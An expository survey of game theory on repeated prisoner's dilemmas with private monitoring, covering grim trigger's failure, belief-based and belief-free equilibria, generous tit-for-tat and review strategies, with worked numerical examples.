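As the signals become more accurate, players have less reason to punish. Errors become rarer, but a player who sees a bad signal still knows that it is an error, and is now surer that the other player saw a good one. Cooperation is also worth more, because false alarms are less likely to end it. When accuracy reaches 1, however, players do have reason to punish, because a bad signal proves that the other player defected, and under grim trigger a player who has defected will go on defecting.

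Wolitzky explains that an observation error, however unlikely, is infinitely more likely than a defection, which has probability zero in equilibrium. In *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, Obara (1999) accordingly describes the equilibrium in which both players use grim trigger as not robust to private noise.

Sekiguchi argues that almost any economic relationship involves some private monitoring, because people often misperceive what others do and the others cannot tell when this has happened. If that is right, the familiar account of cooperation based on grim trigger relies on the special case of perfect monitoring.

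Greater patience doesn't solve the problem either. Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, studied the general class of trigger strategies, in which a player who starts defecting never cooperates again. If the players are patient enough, every equilibrium in such strategies gives them close to the worst payoff they can force on each other, which is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. Patience makes grim trigger work under perfect monitoring, but with private signals it makes a player more reluctant to end a valuable relationship over what is probably a mistake.

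### The loss of common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Under perfect monitoring the whole history of play is common knowledge, and under public monitoring the history of signals is. Kandori attributes the complexity of games with private monitoring to the lack of such shared information. Even at an accuracy of 0.999, when each player is almost certain of what the other saw, the history of signals is not common knowledge.

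Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that it need not be. Two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action pays well only if conditions are right and both choose it, and a player who chooses it alone suffers a large loss. Conditions are probably not right, and only the first player learns whether they are. If they are, the first player's computer sends a message to the second player's computer, and the two computers then keep confirming each other's messages. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

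If the second player receives nothing, it assumes that conditions are wrong and plays safe. If the first player sends a message and gets no reply, either the message or the reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. The first player therefore thinks that the other has probably heard nothing and will play safe, so it plays safe too. The same reasoning applies to any later message that goes unanswered, so both players choose the safe action however many confirmations they exchange, even though both know that conditions are right. If it were common knowledge that conditions are right, they could both choose the risky action and do better.

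Players in a repeated game have trouble switching from cooperation to punishment, much as players in Rubinstein's game have trouble leaving a poor outcome. A player gains from punishing only if she expects the other to punish too, and a private bad signal, however reliable, gives her no reason to expect that. Each player therefore keeps treating the other well, and cooperation fails because neither has any punishment to fear.

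### Which premises can go

Full support is hard to avoid, since few real signals rule out error altogether. Wolitzky identifies ways to avoid the result by relaxing three of the other premises. If players randomize, a bad signal can be evidence of a real defection. When signals have accuracy 0.9, a bad one raises a player's estimate of the chance that the other defected from 5% to 32%. This means, in Bhaskar and van Damme's words, that "cooperation requires defection". Correlated signals can make punishment worthwhile even when nobody randomizes. And if each player's strategy keeps the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, the other can respond to signals that carry no information, though Cavounidis and colleagues find that with independent signals no such strategies remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. Matsushima's theorem also applies only to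 players who cannot talk to each other.

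## Cooperation that relies on guessing what the other side saw

A player who receives a bad signal will punish only if the signal changes their estimate of what the other player will do next. Under Matsushima's theorem, this can happen only if the players' errors are correlated or the players randomize. Theorists call equilibria that rely on such inferences belief-based.

### Signals that nearly always agree

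Suppose again that both players intend to play grim trigger, both cooperate in round one, and one of them receives a bad signal. If the signals are independent with accuracy 0.9, the other player is still cooperating with probability 90%. With the highly correlated signals tabulated earlier, that probability is 10%.

In the running example, a player who sees a bad signal should not punish if there is even a 10% chance that the other is still cooperating. Against a player who is still cooperating, restarting grim trigger is worth 6.54 and defecting is worth 1.38. Against one who has begun to punish, restarting grim trigger loses 0.28. Overlooking the signal is therefore worth about 0.1 × 6.54 − 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.40, while punishing is worth 0.1 × 1.38 = 0.14. The player would punish only if the chance that the other had also seen a bad signal exceeded about 95%.

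Mailath and Morris (2006) asked in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* which equilibria survive when a public signal becomes slightly private. They call monitoring almost public if each player can translate its private signal into a value of some public signal and be nearly certain that the others have arrived at the same value.

Grim trigger can fail no matter how closely the players' signals agree. Suppose the players in the running example see a public signal that is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one defects and 0.25 if both defect. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium. Now suppose each player reads the signal privately, and the two readings differ once in a thousand times.

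A player whose first reading is bad starts to defect, since the chance that the other player saw a good one is only 0.1%. Suppose the player's next readings are all good. Each is twice as likely if the other is still cooperating (0.5 against 0.25), so each doubles the odds that the other missed the first bad signal. After seven good readings, the chance is about 11%. In this example, cooperating again becomes worthwhile at about 10%, so the player abandons the punishment. If the readings differed only once in a million times, the player would need 17 good readings to reach the same point. Such runs are rare but have positive probability, and an equilibrium strategy has to be a best reply after them too.

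Mailath and Morris show that this cannot happen in a strict equilibrium with bounded recall, provided the signals are close enough to public. Bounded recall means that a player's action depends only on a fixed number of the latest signals. With the highly correlated signals tabulated earlier, two cooperating players see the same signal in 98% of rounds. Their last five signals all agree about 90% of the time, but their last hundred all agree only 13% of the time. The chance that the last five agree approaches 100% as the signals become closer to public, but agreement over the whole history still becomes less likely as the game goes on.

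Strictness is needed because the players still cannot be completely certain of each other's signals. A small doubt doesn't change a player's choice if following the strategy is better than any alternative by some margin, but even the smallest doubt could change it if two actions were equally good.

Many familiar strategies lack bounded recall. Under grim trigger, one bad signal matters forever. The four-round price war described earlier also lacks bounded recall, even though the war ends. If the price is low in every round, firms that follow the strategy repeat a cycle of one collusive round and four rounds of war. If one firm enters this cycle a round late, it stays a round behind for as long as prices remain low, and it cannot detect this from any fixed number of recent prices.

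Mailath and Morris prove a partial converse for strategies with finitely many states in which early signals can affect behaviour indefinitely. No strict equilibrium in such strategies remains an equilibrium if the private signals are varied enough, even when they are arbitrarily close to public. With varied signals, a player may be able to distinguish two kinds of good signal, one of which is more likely when the other player is cooperating. A run of signals of the more likely kind can then undermine a punishment that would have worked if all good signals looked alike.

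When Mailath and Morris wrote, no one knew in general how much players lose by using only bounded recall. They cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota showing that, in some prisoner's dilemmas with public signals, the restriction drastically shrinks the set of payoffs available to players who always act alike. They also correct an error in their earlier folk theorem for signals that are both almost public and almost perfect, which relied on a strategy they had wrongly taken to have bounded recall. Mailath and Olszewski (2008) repaired the result in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, using strategies that do have bounded recall.

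### Starting with a random choice

Two traders who inspect their goods separately may have no common source of error, so they need some other reason to act on a bad signal. *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 1997) first proved that players with private signals who cannot communicate can come close to full cooperation. Each player randomizes once, before the first round, between grim trigger and permanent defection. The probabilities make the other player indifferent between the two strategies, and so willing to randomize as well.

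Suppose the other player chose grim trigger with probability 0.8. A player with independent signals of accuracy 0.9 cooperates in round one and receives a bad signal. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the other chose grim trigger falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08/0.26 = 0.31.

The chance that the other player will cooperate in round two is 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.28, slightly lower than 0.31 because a grim trigger player may itself have received a false alarm.

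However, the players randomize only once, and the effect on their beliefs wears off. After a long run of good signals, a player can be almost certain that the other chose grim trigger, so one might expect the player to dismiss the next bad signal as an error. That would bring back the original problem.

False alarms prevent this, because even a player who certainly began with grim trigger may have seen a bad signal in the previous round and be about to defect. For a player who has cooperated throughout, starting from a prior of 0.8, the table gives the chance that the other is cooperating in the round that produces the bad signal, then the chance that the other will cooperate in the next round.

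| Good signals before the first bad one | Before the bad signal | After the bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Many | 0.89 | 0.42 |

Good signals never raise the estimate above 0.89. A bad signal after a long good run has two likely explanations, which are about equally probable. Either the player's current signal is wrong, or the other player got a wrong signal one round earlier and has started to defect. More accurate signals make both errors rarer but don't change their relative likelihood much. At an accuracy of 0.99, the estimate peaks at 0.99 and a bad signal cuts it to 0.49.

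### A threshold for cooperating

Sekiguchi proved that a player should cooperate when it is nearly sure that the other is cooperating, and defect when it is nearly sure that the other is defecting. Obara notes that the proof did not settle what a player should do with an estimate in between. The proof also applied only to some prisoner's dilemmas. Bhaskar and Obara (2002), in *Belief-based equilibria in the repeated prisoners' dilemma with private monitoring*, removed this restriction by making a player's action depend only on its estimate of the chance that the other is continuing to cooperate.

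In a 2000 working paper, they define the strategy by a threshold, π. The player cooperates if its estimate is above π and defects if below. At exactly π, grim trigger and permanent defection are equally good, so π is also the probability with which each player chooses grim trigger at the start.

This works only if one bad signal always takes the estimate below π and an unbroken run of good signals keeps it above. With accuracy 0.9, π must therefore lie between 0.42 and 0.89. Bhaskar and Obara's proof uses the slightly stricter requirement that π exceed one half.

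A player who has begun to defect must also want to continue. Suppose a player defects after its estimate of the probability that the other is still cooperating has fallen to 0.42. If it then receives a good signal, the other was probably still cooperating in that round but has very probably noticed the defection and will now punish it, so the estimate falls to 0.09. After a bad signal, the estimate falls below 0.01. Once a player has defected, every signal lowers its estimate further, so it has no reason to return to cooperation.

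### Making patient players less patient

The construction fails in the running example because δ = 0.95 is too high. A patient player has much to gain from continuing to cooperate and little to lose by trying, so π is only 0.08. After a long run of good signals, a bad one leaves the player's estimate at 0.42, well above π, so the player would ignore it. The players would also have to start with permanent defection 92% of the time.

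Less patient players care more about the immediate gain from defecting, which raises the threshold. Sekiguchi therefore solves the problem for a low discount factor first, as do Bhaskar and Obara. They then adapt the solution to patient players using a device from Glenn Ellison's work on random matching. The players divide the relationship into several interleaved games and keep a separate record for each, so a bad signal in one game has no effect on the others. With 24 games, rounds 1, 25, 49 and so on form one game, and rounds 2, 26, 50 and so on form another.

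Successive rounds of the same game are now 24 rounds apart, so the discount factor within each game is 0.95²⁴, or 0.29. The threshold rises to 0.82, which is within the required range. A player who receives a bad signal in round 3 defects in rounds 27, 51 and so on, but keeps cooperating in the other games that have gone well. The punishment puts only a small part of the relationship at risk, so the player is willing to carry it out.

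The number of games has to be chosen with some care. The average payoffs below are per round of the whole relationship.

| Interleaved games | Discount factor within each game | Threshold π | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.08 | Players ignore bad signals after a good run |
| 18 | 0.40 | 0.53 | Equilibrium with average payoff 0.42 |
| 21 | 0.34 | 0.66 | Equilibrium with average payoff 0.57 |
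| 24 | 0.29 | 0.82 | Equilibrium with average payoff 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.87 | Equilibrium with average payoff 0.81 |
| 26 | 0.26 | 0.93 | Players defect even after good signals |

The payoff rises with the number of games because a higher threshold also means players are more likely to start by cooperating. But with 26 games, the threshold is above the highest estimate that good signals can sustain.

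These payoffs look respectable partly because the players are slow to punish. If δ is the probability that the relationship continues, there is only a 29% chance that any of the 24 games reaches a second round. Most cooperation happens before any punishment could begin, and the remote prospect of punishment is just enough to support it. Within each game, cooperation still ends permanently after the first false alarm.

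A simpler method is available if all players can observe the same random event, such as a lottery draw. In each round, they use the draw to decide whether to continue the current game or forget the past and start again. In the running example, continuing with probability 0.31 would lower the effective discount factor from 0.95 to 0.29. Since both players see the draw, they restart in the same round. They can also set the probability exactly, whereas the number of games has to be a whole number.

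### What the results establish

Sekiguchi showed that the players' average payoff can get arbitrarily close to 1 if they are patient and the signals are accurate enough. Bhaskar and Obara proved this for every two-player prisoner's dilemma in which steady cooperation is the best symmetric outcome. With a public random draw, any δ above g/(1 + g) is patient enough, so the players need not be very patient.

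A payoff closer to 1 requires more accurate monitoring, whereas in the usual folk theorem only patience has to vary, as Sekiguchi (2000) points out. At an accuracy of 0.9, interleaving achieves a payoff of at most 0.81 in the running example. At 0.99, dividing the relationship into 30 games gives about 0.92. More patience would allow a finer choice of discount factor but would not remove the loss from false alarms.

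In a more general version with many possible signals, Bhaskar and Obara require false alarms to be rare, so that when both players cooperate, both nearly always receive good signals. Players can miss defections more often. Roughly, the chance of a bad signal after a defection only has to stay above some fixed level as false alarms become rarer.

Unequal outcomes are also possible under further conditions. One player defects while the other nearly always cooperates, until a public draw ends this phase. The favoured player then begins to cooperate if its last signal was good, which rewards the other for having cooperated. In the running example, the favoured player's average payoff approaches 1.2 and the other's approaches 0 as the errors vanish. By mixing such arrangements, the players can approximate any feasible and individually rational payoffs if g is at least as large as l and the errors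 are not too negatively correlated. The condition on g and l is unnecessary if both players are at least as likely to err together as a given player is to err alone.

Larger groups make the inferences harder. Obara explains that a player may believe that one member of a group has started to defect while the others are still cooperating. Cooperating for longer might then stop the others from defecting, so it is no longer obvious when to punish. Obara has each player defect after a bad signal about any one member, but this solution needs extra assumptions about how errors are distributed across the group. With suitable signals, a player who sees one bad signal expects others to have seen some too, and stops cooperating with the whole group. Sekiguchi (2000) applies the original construction to a group of traders who barter goods of uncertain quality.

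The two-player proof is manageable because the other player is always following either grim trigger or permanent defection, so a single number describes a player's belief about which one. If the other player could be following any of k plans, the player would have to track k − 1 numbers, and each new signal would change them all. Wolitzky calls such constructions delicate and difficult to generalize. Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, observes that the inferences soon become complicated even when the strategies are simple, so researchers have had to study special examples or turn to computation.

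Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, gave a more systematic way to check whether a strategy can be an equilibrium. For any strategy with finitely many states, such as grim trigger with its cooperative and punishing states, they give exact conditions for whether it can be an equilibrium from some random choice of starting states, which may be correlated between the players. Somebody still has to propose the strategy, and the players have to draw the right inferences from what they see.

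## Belief-free equilibria

In the early 2000s, theorists found a way to sustain cooperation without requiring players to infer what the other player has seen. Each player behaves so that the other earns the same from cooperating as from defecting, whatever has happened so far. What a player should do therefore doesn't depend on their beliefs about the other player's signals.

In *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Piccione (2002) used this idea to prove a partial folk theorem for almost perfect private signals. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki proved the same result that year with a much simpler construction, according to Olszewski's *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2007). Kandori also gives some credit to Obara's 1999 paper.

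### What the definition requires

The general definition comes from *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004). In a belief-free equilibrium between two players, after every pair of private histories of the same length, the rest of each player's strategy is a best reply to the rest of the other's. A sequential equilibrium requires only that each player's strategy be a best reply on average, given what that player believes about the other's history. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) explains the difference by imagining that a player secretly learns the other's history. In a belief-free equilibrium, that player would still have no reason to change strategy.

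Grim trigger is not a belief-free equilibrium, because a player's best response to a bad signal depends on whether the other player has started punishing. Permanent defection by both players is belief-free, because defecting is the best response to someone who will always defect, whatever a player has observed.

A strategy that rewards and punishes must cooperate after some private histories and defect after others. In a belief-free equilibrium, each of these actions must be a best reply whatever the other player has seen. A player whose behaviour responds to its signals at all must therefore always be indifferent between the possible responses, and the other player's strategy must create that indifference.

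### A good state and a bad state

Wolitzky describes a version of Ely and Välimäki's strategy in which each player is always in one of two states. In the good state, the player cooperates, then stays in that state after a good signal or moves to the bad state with probability α after a bad one. In the bad state, the player defects, then stays in that state after a bad signal or returns to the good state with probability β after a good one.

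Let V<sub>G</sub> be a player's average payoff from now on when the other player is in the good state, and V<sub>B</sub> the same when the other is in the bad state. Under perfect monitoring, indifference requires

V<sub>G</sub> = (1 − δ) + δV<sub>G</sub> = (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ[αV<sub>B</sub> + (1 − α)V<sub>G</sub>]

V<sub>B</sub> = δV<sub>B</sub> = −(1 − δ)l + δ[βV<sub>G</sub> + (1 − β)V<sub>B</sub>].

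In the first line, the player can cooperate, which leaves the opponent in the good state, or defect, which earns 1 + g but may move the opponent to the bad state. In the second line, the player can defect, which leaves the opponent in the bad state, or cooperate, which loses l but may return the opponent to the good state. The solution is V<sub>G</sub> = 1, V<sub>B</sub> = 0, α = g(1 − δ)/δ and β = l(1 − δ)/δ.

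In the running example, α and β are both about 1.3%. A defection gains 0.25, but there is a 1.3% chance that the player then loses a payoff of 1 in every later round. Those payoffs have a present value of 19, so the expected loss is also 0.25.

With signals of accuracy p, a cooperator sometimes triggers punishment by accident, and a defector sometimes escapes it. The four equations become

V<sub>G</sub> = (1 − δ) + δ[V<sub>G</sub> − (1 − p)α(V<sub>G</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)]

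V<sub>G</sub> = (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ[V<sub>G</sub> − pα(V<sub>G</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)]

V<sub>B</sub> = δ[V<sub>B</sub> + (1 − p)β(V<sub>G</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)]

V<sub>B</sub> = −(1 − δ)l + δ[V<sub>B</sub> + pβ(V<sub>G</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)].

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the expected cost of punishment, and substituting this back gives

V<sub>G</sub> = 1 − g(1 − p)/(2p − 1).

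The other pair of equations gives V<sub>B</sub> = l(1 − p)/(2p − 1) in the same way. At an accuracy of 0.9, V<sub>G</sub> is 0.969, V<sub>B</sub> is 0.031, and the switching probabilities rise to about 1.8%. *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) derives the same expression for V<sub>G</sub>. The strategy is an equilibrium as long as neither switching probability has to exceed 1.

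In these equations, a player's payoff depends only on the other player's state. The players can therefore reach unequal outcomes by choosing their starting states at random. To give the first player a payoff of 0.8 and the second 0.5, the second player starts in the good state with probability 0.82 and the first with probability 0.5.

Starting from mutual cooperation, one of the players moves to the bad state about once in 285 rounds. It then takes about 32 more rounds, on average, before that player switches back or the other also moves to the bad state. Since g = l, the two states are symmetric, and in the very long run each player spends half the time in the bad state. The payoff is still 0.969 because most games end long before then, after 20 rounds on average. More patient players switch proportionally less often, so they too put little weight on the eventual breakdown.

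### Generous tit-for-tat

When g equals l, as in the running example, players can use a simpler strategy that does not break down over time. Cooperating then lowers a player's own payoff by g and raises the other player's by 1 + g, whatever the other player does. In the running example, these amounts are 0.25 and 1.25.

Under generous tit-for-tat, a player cooperates with one probability after a good signal and a lower probability after a bad one, and ignores everything else, including their own last action. Biologists studied such strategies in the 1980s and 1990s as an explanation of cooperation among animals. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, show when generous tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, and the condition takes only a few steps to derive.

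1. A player who cooperates instead of defecting gives up g today.
2. Cooperating raises the chance that the other player sees a good signal from 1 − p to p, an increase of 2p − 1.
3. A good signal makes the other player more likely to cooperate in the next round. The increase is the gap between its two cooperation rates.
4. The other player's cooperation is worth 1 + g, and it comes one round later, so its value today is δ(1 + g).

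Nothing after the next round needs to be counted, because the other player's later actions depend only on later signals. The player is indifferent if the cost in the first step equals the expected benefit, g = δ(2p − 1)(1 + g) × gap, which means that

gap = g / [δ(2p − 1)(1 + g)].

At an accuracy of 0.9, the gap is 0.25/(0.95 × 0.8 × 1.25), or about 0.26. A player who always cooperates after a good signal must therefore cooperate about 74% of the time after a bad one. At an accuracy of 0.7, the gap is about 0.53.

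With any smaller gap, the other player would do best to defect in every round. A larger gap is also a problem. Ordinary tit-for-tat copies the last signal, so its gap is 1. If signals have accuracy 0.9, cooperating against a tit-for-tat player lowers a player's current payoff by 0.25 and brings an expected benefit of 0.95 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.95 in the next round. The best reply is to always cooperate, even after bad signals, so tit-for-tat fails as grim trigger does, because the players do not want to carry out the punishment.

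The formula fixes the difference between a player's cooperation rates after good and bad signals, but not the rates themselves. At an accuracy of 0.9, two players who cooperate 100% of the time after good signals and 74% after bad ones are in equilibrium, and in the long run they cooperate in about 97% of rounds. Rates of 60% and 34% are also an equilibrium, with cooperation in about 46% of rounds, and so are rates of 26% and 0%, with cooperation in about 3%. Like the folk theorem under perfect monitoring, the formula leaves open how much cooperation there will be.

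Each player's gap also has to fit the other player's circumstances rather than its own. If one trader gains more from skimping, the other must react more strongly to disappointing deliveries. To set the gap exactly, a player would have to know how much the other stands to gain and how patient the other is. A gap of 0.263 makes a player with a discount factor of 0.95 indifferent, but a player with a discount factor of 0.96 requires a gap of 0.260. This explains why Cavounidis and colleagues found no such strategy that works at every high discount factor.

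### What false alarms cost

The most cooperative version always rewards a good signal. Because each player is indifferent, one can work out its payoff by supposing that it cooperates in every round. The other player then sees a bad signal with probability 1 − p and responds by defecting with a probability equal to the gap. Each such defection costs the player 1 + g, so its average payoff is

1 − (1 + g)(1 − p) × gap = 1 − g(1 − p)/[δ(2p − 1)].

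This holds exactly if the players also defect in round one with the same small probability, as in the strategies that Olszewski describes. For g = l = 0.25 and δ = 0.95, the payoff is about 0.97 at an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.80 at 0.7. The table gives more values.

| Accuracy of signals | Gap | Cooperation after a bad signal | Chance that a cooperator faces defection in the next round | Average payoff |
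|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 79% | 0.2% | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 74% | 2.6% | 0.967 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 65% | 7.0% | 0.912 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 47% | 15.8% | 0.803 |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 30% | 24.6% | 0.693 |
| 0.605 | 1.00 | 0% | 39.5% | 0.507 |

These payoffs are higher than those of interleaved grim trigger, which reached at most 0.81 at an accuracy of 0.9. Generous tit-for-tat does better because a false alarm usually has no consequence, and when it has one, the players soon return to cooperation.

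As the signals get worse, players using generous tit-for-tat have to punish more harshly, whereas a court would normally be slower to convict on weaker evidence. The difference is that these players punish to make defection unprofitable, not because they have concluded that the other player is guilty. When the signal is less informative about what the other player did, the response to it has to be stronger to have the same effect on that player's incentives. Kayaba and colleagues later tested this prediction on laboratory subjects.

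Poor signals therefore reduce payoffs in two ways. When accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7, false alarms become three times as common and players are twice as likely to punish each one. A cooperator is then six times as likely to suffer an undeserved defection, and the payoff loss is also six times as large.

At an accuracy of about 0.605, the gap reaches 1 and generous tit-for-tat becomes ordinary tit-for-tat. Two players using it with noisy signals eventually cooperate only half the time, because each false alarm sets off a series of retaliations that only another error can end. Below this accuracy the gap would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. In the running example, the two-state strategy also fails below this accuracy, because the players would have to move to the bad state with a probability greater than 1.

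The loss remains even when the players are very patient. As δ approaches 1, the payoff from generous tit-for-tat approaches 0.969 when accuracy is 0.9 and 0.8125 when accuracy is 0.7. If the players are certain to cooperate in the first period, their payoff is 1 − g(1 − p)/(2p − 1), which equals V<sub>G</sub> in the two-state strategy, at any discount factor that allows the equilibrium. Iwasaki and colleagues report that this payoff is the highest average payoff of any belief-free equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

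It is also the best payoff partners could reach if they always acted alike and saw one public signal, which is bad with probability 1 − p if both comply and p if one cheats. So players with private signals need not do worse than they would with a public signal and joint punishments such as price wars.

Players with two public signals, however, could avoid the loss altogether by paying fines to each other. In a belief-free equilibrium with an accuracy of 0.9, punishment lowers a player's expected payoff by 0.3125 whenever the other player sees a bad signal. This equals the smallest fine that would sustain cooperation, but the other player doesn't receive it. A player who gained from punishing would no longer be indifferent and would punish after good signals too, so the punishment has to be a pure loss. With conditionally independent signals, players can reduce this loss by reviewing many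 rounds of signals before they react. Matsushima (2004) used this method in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* to prove a folk theorem without any condition on accuracy.

### How much belief-free strategies can achieve

Both strategies described so far treat the two players alike and give neither a payoff above 1. The folk theorem also covers unequal payoffs, which the players can reach by agreeing in advance on rounds in which one of them may defect without being punished.

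Olszewski considers the case g = l = 1. The most lopsided outcome gives the favoured player 1.5 and the other player 0. It would arise if the favoured player defected in every second round while the other always cooperated. But the other player needs an incentive to cooperate in every round, and the favoured player can provide it only in rounds when it is not already defecting. With exactly half the rounds available, the required probabilities of punishment add up to slightly more than 1. Olszewski therefore lets the favoured player defect in m out of every 2m + 1 rounds, which leaves one extra round for incentives. With nearly perfect signals, the payoffs approach 1.5 and 0 as m grows and the players become patient.

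Ely and colleagues worked out what belief-free equilibria can achieve in any two-player game. They start from a regime, which is the set of actions that are optimal for each player in a given round. In the example above, the favoured player has one optimal action in some rounds and two in the others. The players can follow a fixed schedule of regimes or use a public random draw to choose one.

Since each player's payoff depends only on the other's history, Ely and colleagues could adapt the self-generation method for public signals. They also showed that two-state strategies can produce every belief-free payoff if a public draw picks the regime. When players are very patient, a player's highest payoff is the most the other can give it while using only fines to keep it willing to take every action in the regime. Its lowest payoff is the least the other can hold it to while using only bonuses.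 Less informative signals never enlarge the set of payoffs that patient players can reach.

In the prisoner's dilemma, these equilibria yield all feasible and individually rational payoffs in the limit, as players become patient and noise disappears. Ely and colleagues call the game exceptional in this respect. Whatever the other player does, a player can ensure that the other gets at least 1 by cooperating, or at most 0 by defecting. Each player can thus set the other's payoff anywhere between 0 and 1, however the other responds.

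Few games have this property. One of their examples resembles a sale in which a customer decides whether to buy and a seller chooses the quality. The customer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Don't buy** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the seller is tempted to cheat here, and the pair's highest total payoff is 4. In belief-free equilibria, even very patient players with almost perfect signals get a total of at most 3.67. The customer must sometimes refuse to buy to punish the seller, so there must be rounds in which the customer is indifferent between buying and refusing. If the seller always supplied high quality and refusing did not affect the customer's later payoffs, buying would be strictly better. Making the customer indifferent loses part of the gains from trade.

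The results for other games vary. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to meet but prefer different places. Belief-free equilibria can reach every efficient outcome of this game, but not some of the inefficient ones that a folk theorem would include. In the stag hunt, where hunting together is best but hunting alone is safer, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round, but belief-free equilibria again cannot reach some other payoffs. Ely and colleagues also give a game whose only one-shot equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 0.2, although both could do better. No belief-free equilibrium improves on that payoff, however patient the players are.

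Olszewski notes that the simple construction does not extend easily to more than two players, though it works in some games that resemble a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

### The missing reason to punish

A player in a belief-free equilibrium neither gains nor loses by punishing after a bad signal, whereas a player using grim trigger loses by doing so. When signal accuracy is 0.9, a player using generous tit-for-tat defects after 26% of bad signals. It would earn exactly as much by defecting after all of them or none. The player therefore has no incentive to choose 26%, yet the other player cooperates only because it expects that rate. Kandori describes the incentives in these equilibria as weak for this reason.

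Randomizing always involves indifference. Sekiguchi's players are indifferent when they choose their strategies at the start, but after that they have a definite reason to react to their signals. In the two-state strategy, by contrast, if both players are known to start in the good state, a player may defect after a bad signal in round one even though it knows the signal is an error. Matsushima's impossibility theorem excludes such reactions by assumption.

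Wolitzky considers small, random changes in taste that make one action slightly more attractive in each round. A player who is otherwise indifferent would presumably choose that action rather than respond to an old signal that no longer matters. Its behaviour would then stop depending on what the other player did, so the other would have no reason to cooperate. Theorists do not fully understand when belief-free equilibria survive such changes. Heller shows that these equilibria are also vulnerable to small groups of players who experiment with other strategies.

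Kandori's own proposal restores a positive reason to punish in some games. In what he calls a weakly belief-free equilibrium, each player needs to estimate the other's latest signal but not the rest of the other's history. He gives an example with g = 0.5 and l = 1/6 in which each player cooperates after a good signal and defects after a bad one. At δ = 0.99, each action is the strict best reply whenever the strategy calls for it. The players' average payoff is about 0.63 to 0.64, depending on how they start, which is higher than earlier belief-free constructions achieve in the same game. But the example depends on correlated signals. After mutual cooperation, at most one player sees a bad signal, so a player who sees one knows that the other saw a good signal and will cooperate next.

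## How far the folk theorems reach

The belief-free strategies described so far fail in the running example when accuracy is below about 0.605, and greater patience lowers that limit only to 0.6. Matsushima's 2004 folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma has no such limit. It requires only that the signals are conditionally independent and carry some information, and that the players are patient enough.

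### Judging many rounds at once

Matsushima's players use review strategies, which go back to Roy Radner's work in 1985. They divide the game into long phases, and each player either cooperates or defects for a whole phase while counting the good signals it receives about the other. A player responds only when the phase ends, and a low count makes it more likely to defect in the next one.

Suppose the signals in the running example have an accuracy of only 0.6. Over 1,000 rounds, a player who cooperates generates about 600 good signals and one who defects about 400, with typical random variation of only about 15. An observer can therefore tell from the total, with almost no doubt, whether the player cooperated or defected, even though a single signal is weak evidence.

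Long phases also reduce the payoff lost to punishment. If the players responded to each signal separately, a bad signal would have to lower the other player's payoff by 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, because defecting gains 0.25 and raises the chance of a bad signal by 20 percentage points. A player who always cooperated would still be punished in 40% of rounds and lose half the payoff from cooperation.

Sugaya (2011), in an early draft of *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, explains how a review avoids most of this loss. The player now loses 1.25 for each good signal by which its total falls short of a target. Each good signal still reduces the penalty by 1.25, so the incentive to cooperate in any one round is unchanged. But the average penalty for an honest player depends only on how far the target is above the expected total. The target has to be somewhat higher than that total,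 because a player who thought it had already met the target would have no reason to keep cooperating.

With a target of 650 good signals in 1,000 rounds, an honest player on average falls 50 signals short and loses 62.5, or 0.06 per round instead of 0.5. In each row of the table, an honest player has less than one chance in a thousand of reaching the target.

| Rounds in a phase | Good signals expected | Target | Average penalty per round |
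|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 76 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 650 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,160 | 0.02 |

The loss falls because the random variation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so a longer phase needs a smaller margin relative to its length. The penalty must be slightly above 1.25 to make up for the small chance that the player reaches the target anyway.

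The other player imposes the penalty by defecting throughout the next phase with a suitable probability. It is willing to do so because it is indifferent between its actions, as in a belief-free equilibrium, but here it has to be indifferent only at the start of each phase.

Within a phase, the scheme relies on independent signals. Because a player's own signals give it no information about the other's count, it always expects to fall short of the target and keeps cooperating. Independence helps here, although it removed any reason to punish under grim trigger. With a public signal, each player could follow its own count and would stop cooperating once the count reached the target.

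The players also have to be very patient. In the running example, a relationship has a 0.6% chance of lasting through one phase of 100 rounds. Sugaya's proof sets the length of a review at the square root of the relationship's average length, so a review of 1,000 rounds requires a relationship that lasts a million rounds on average.

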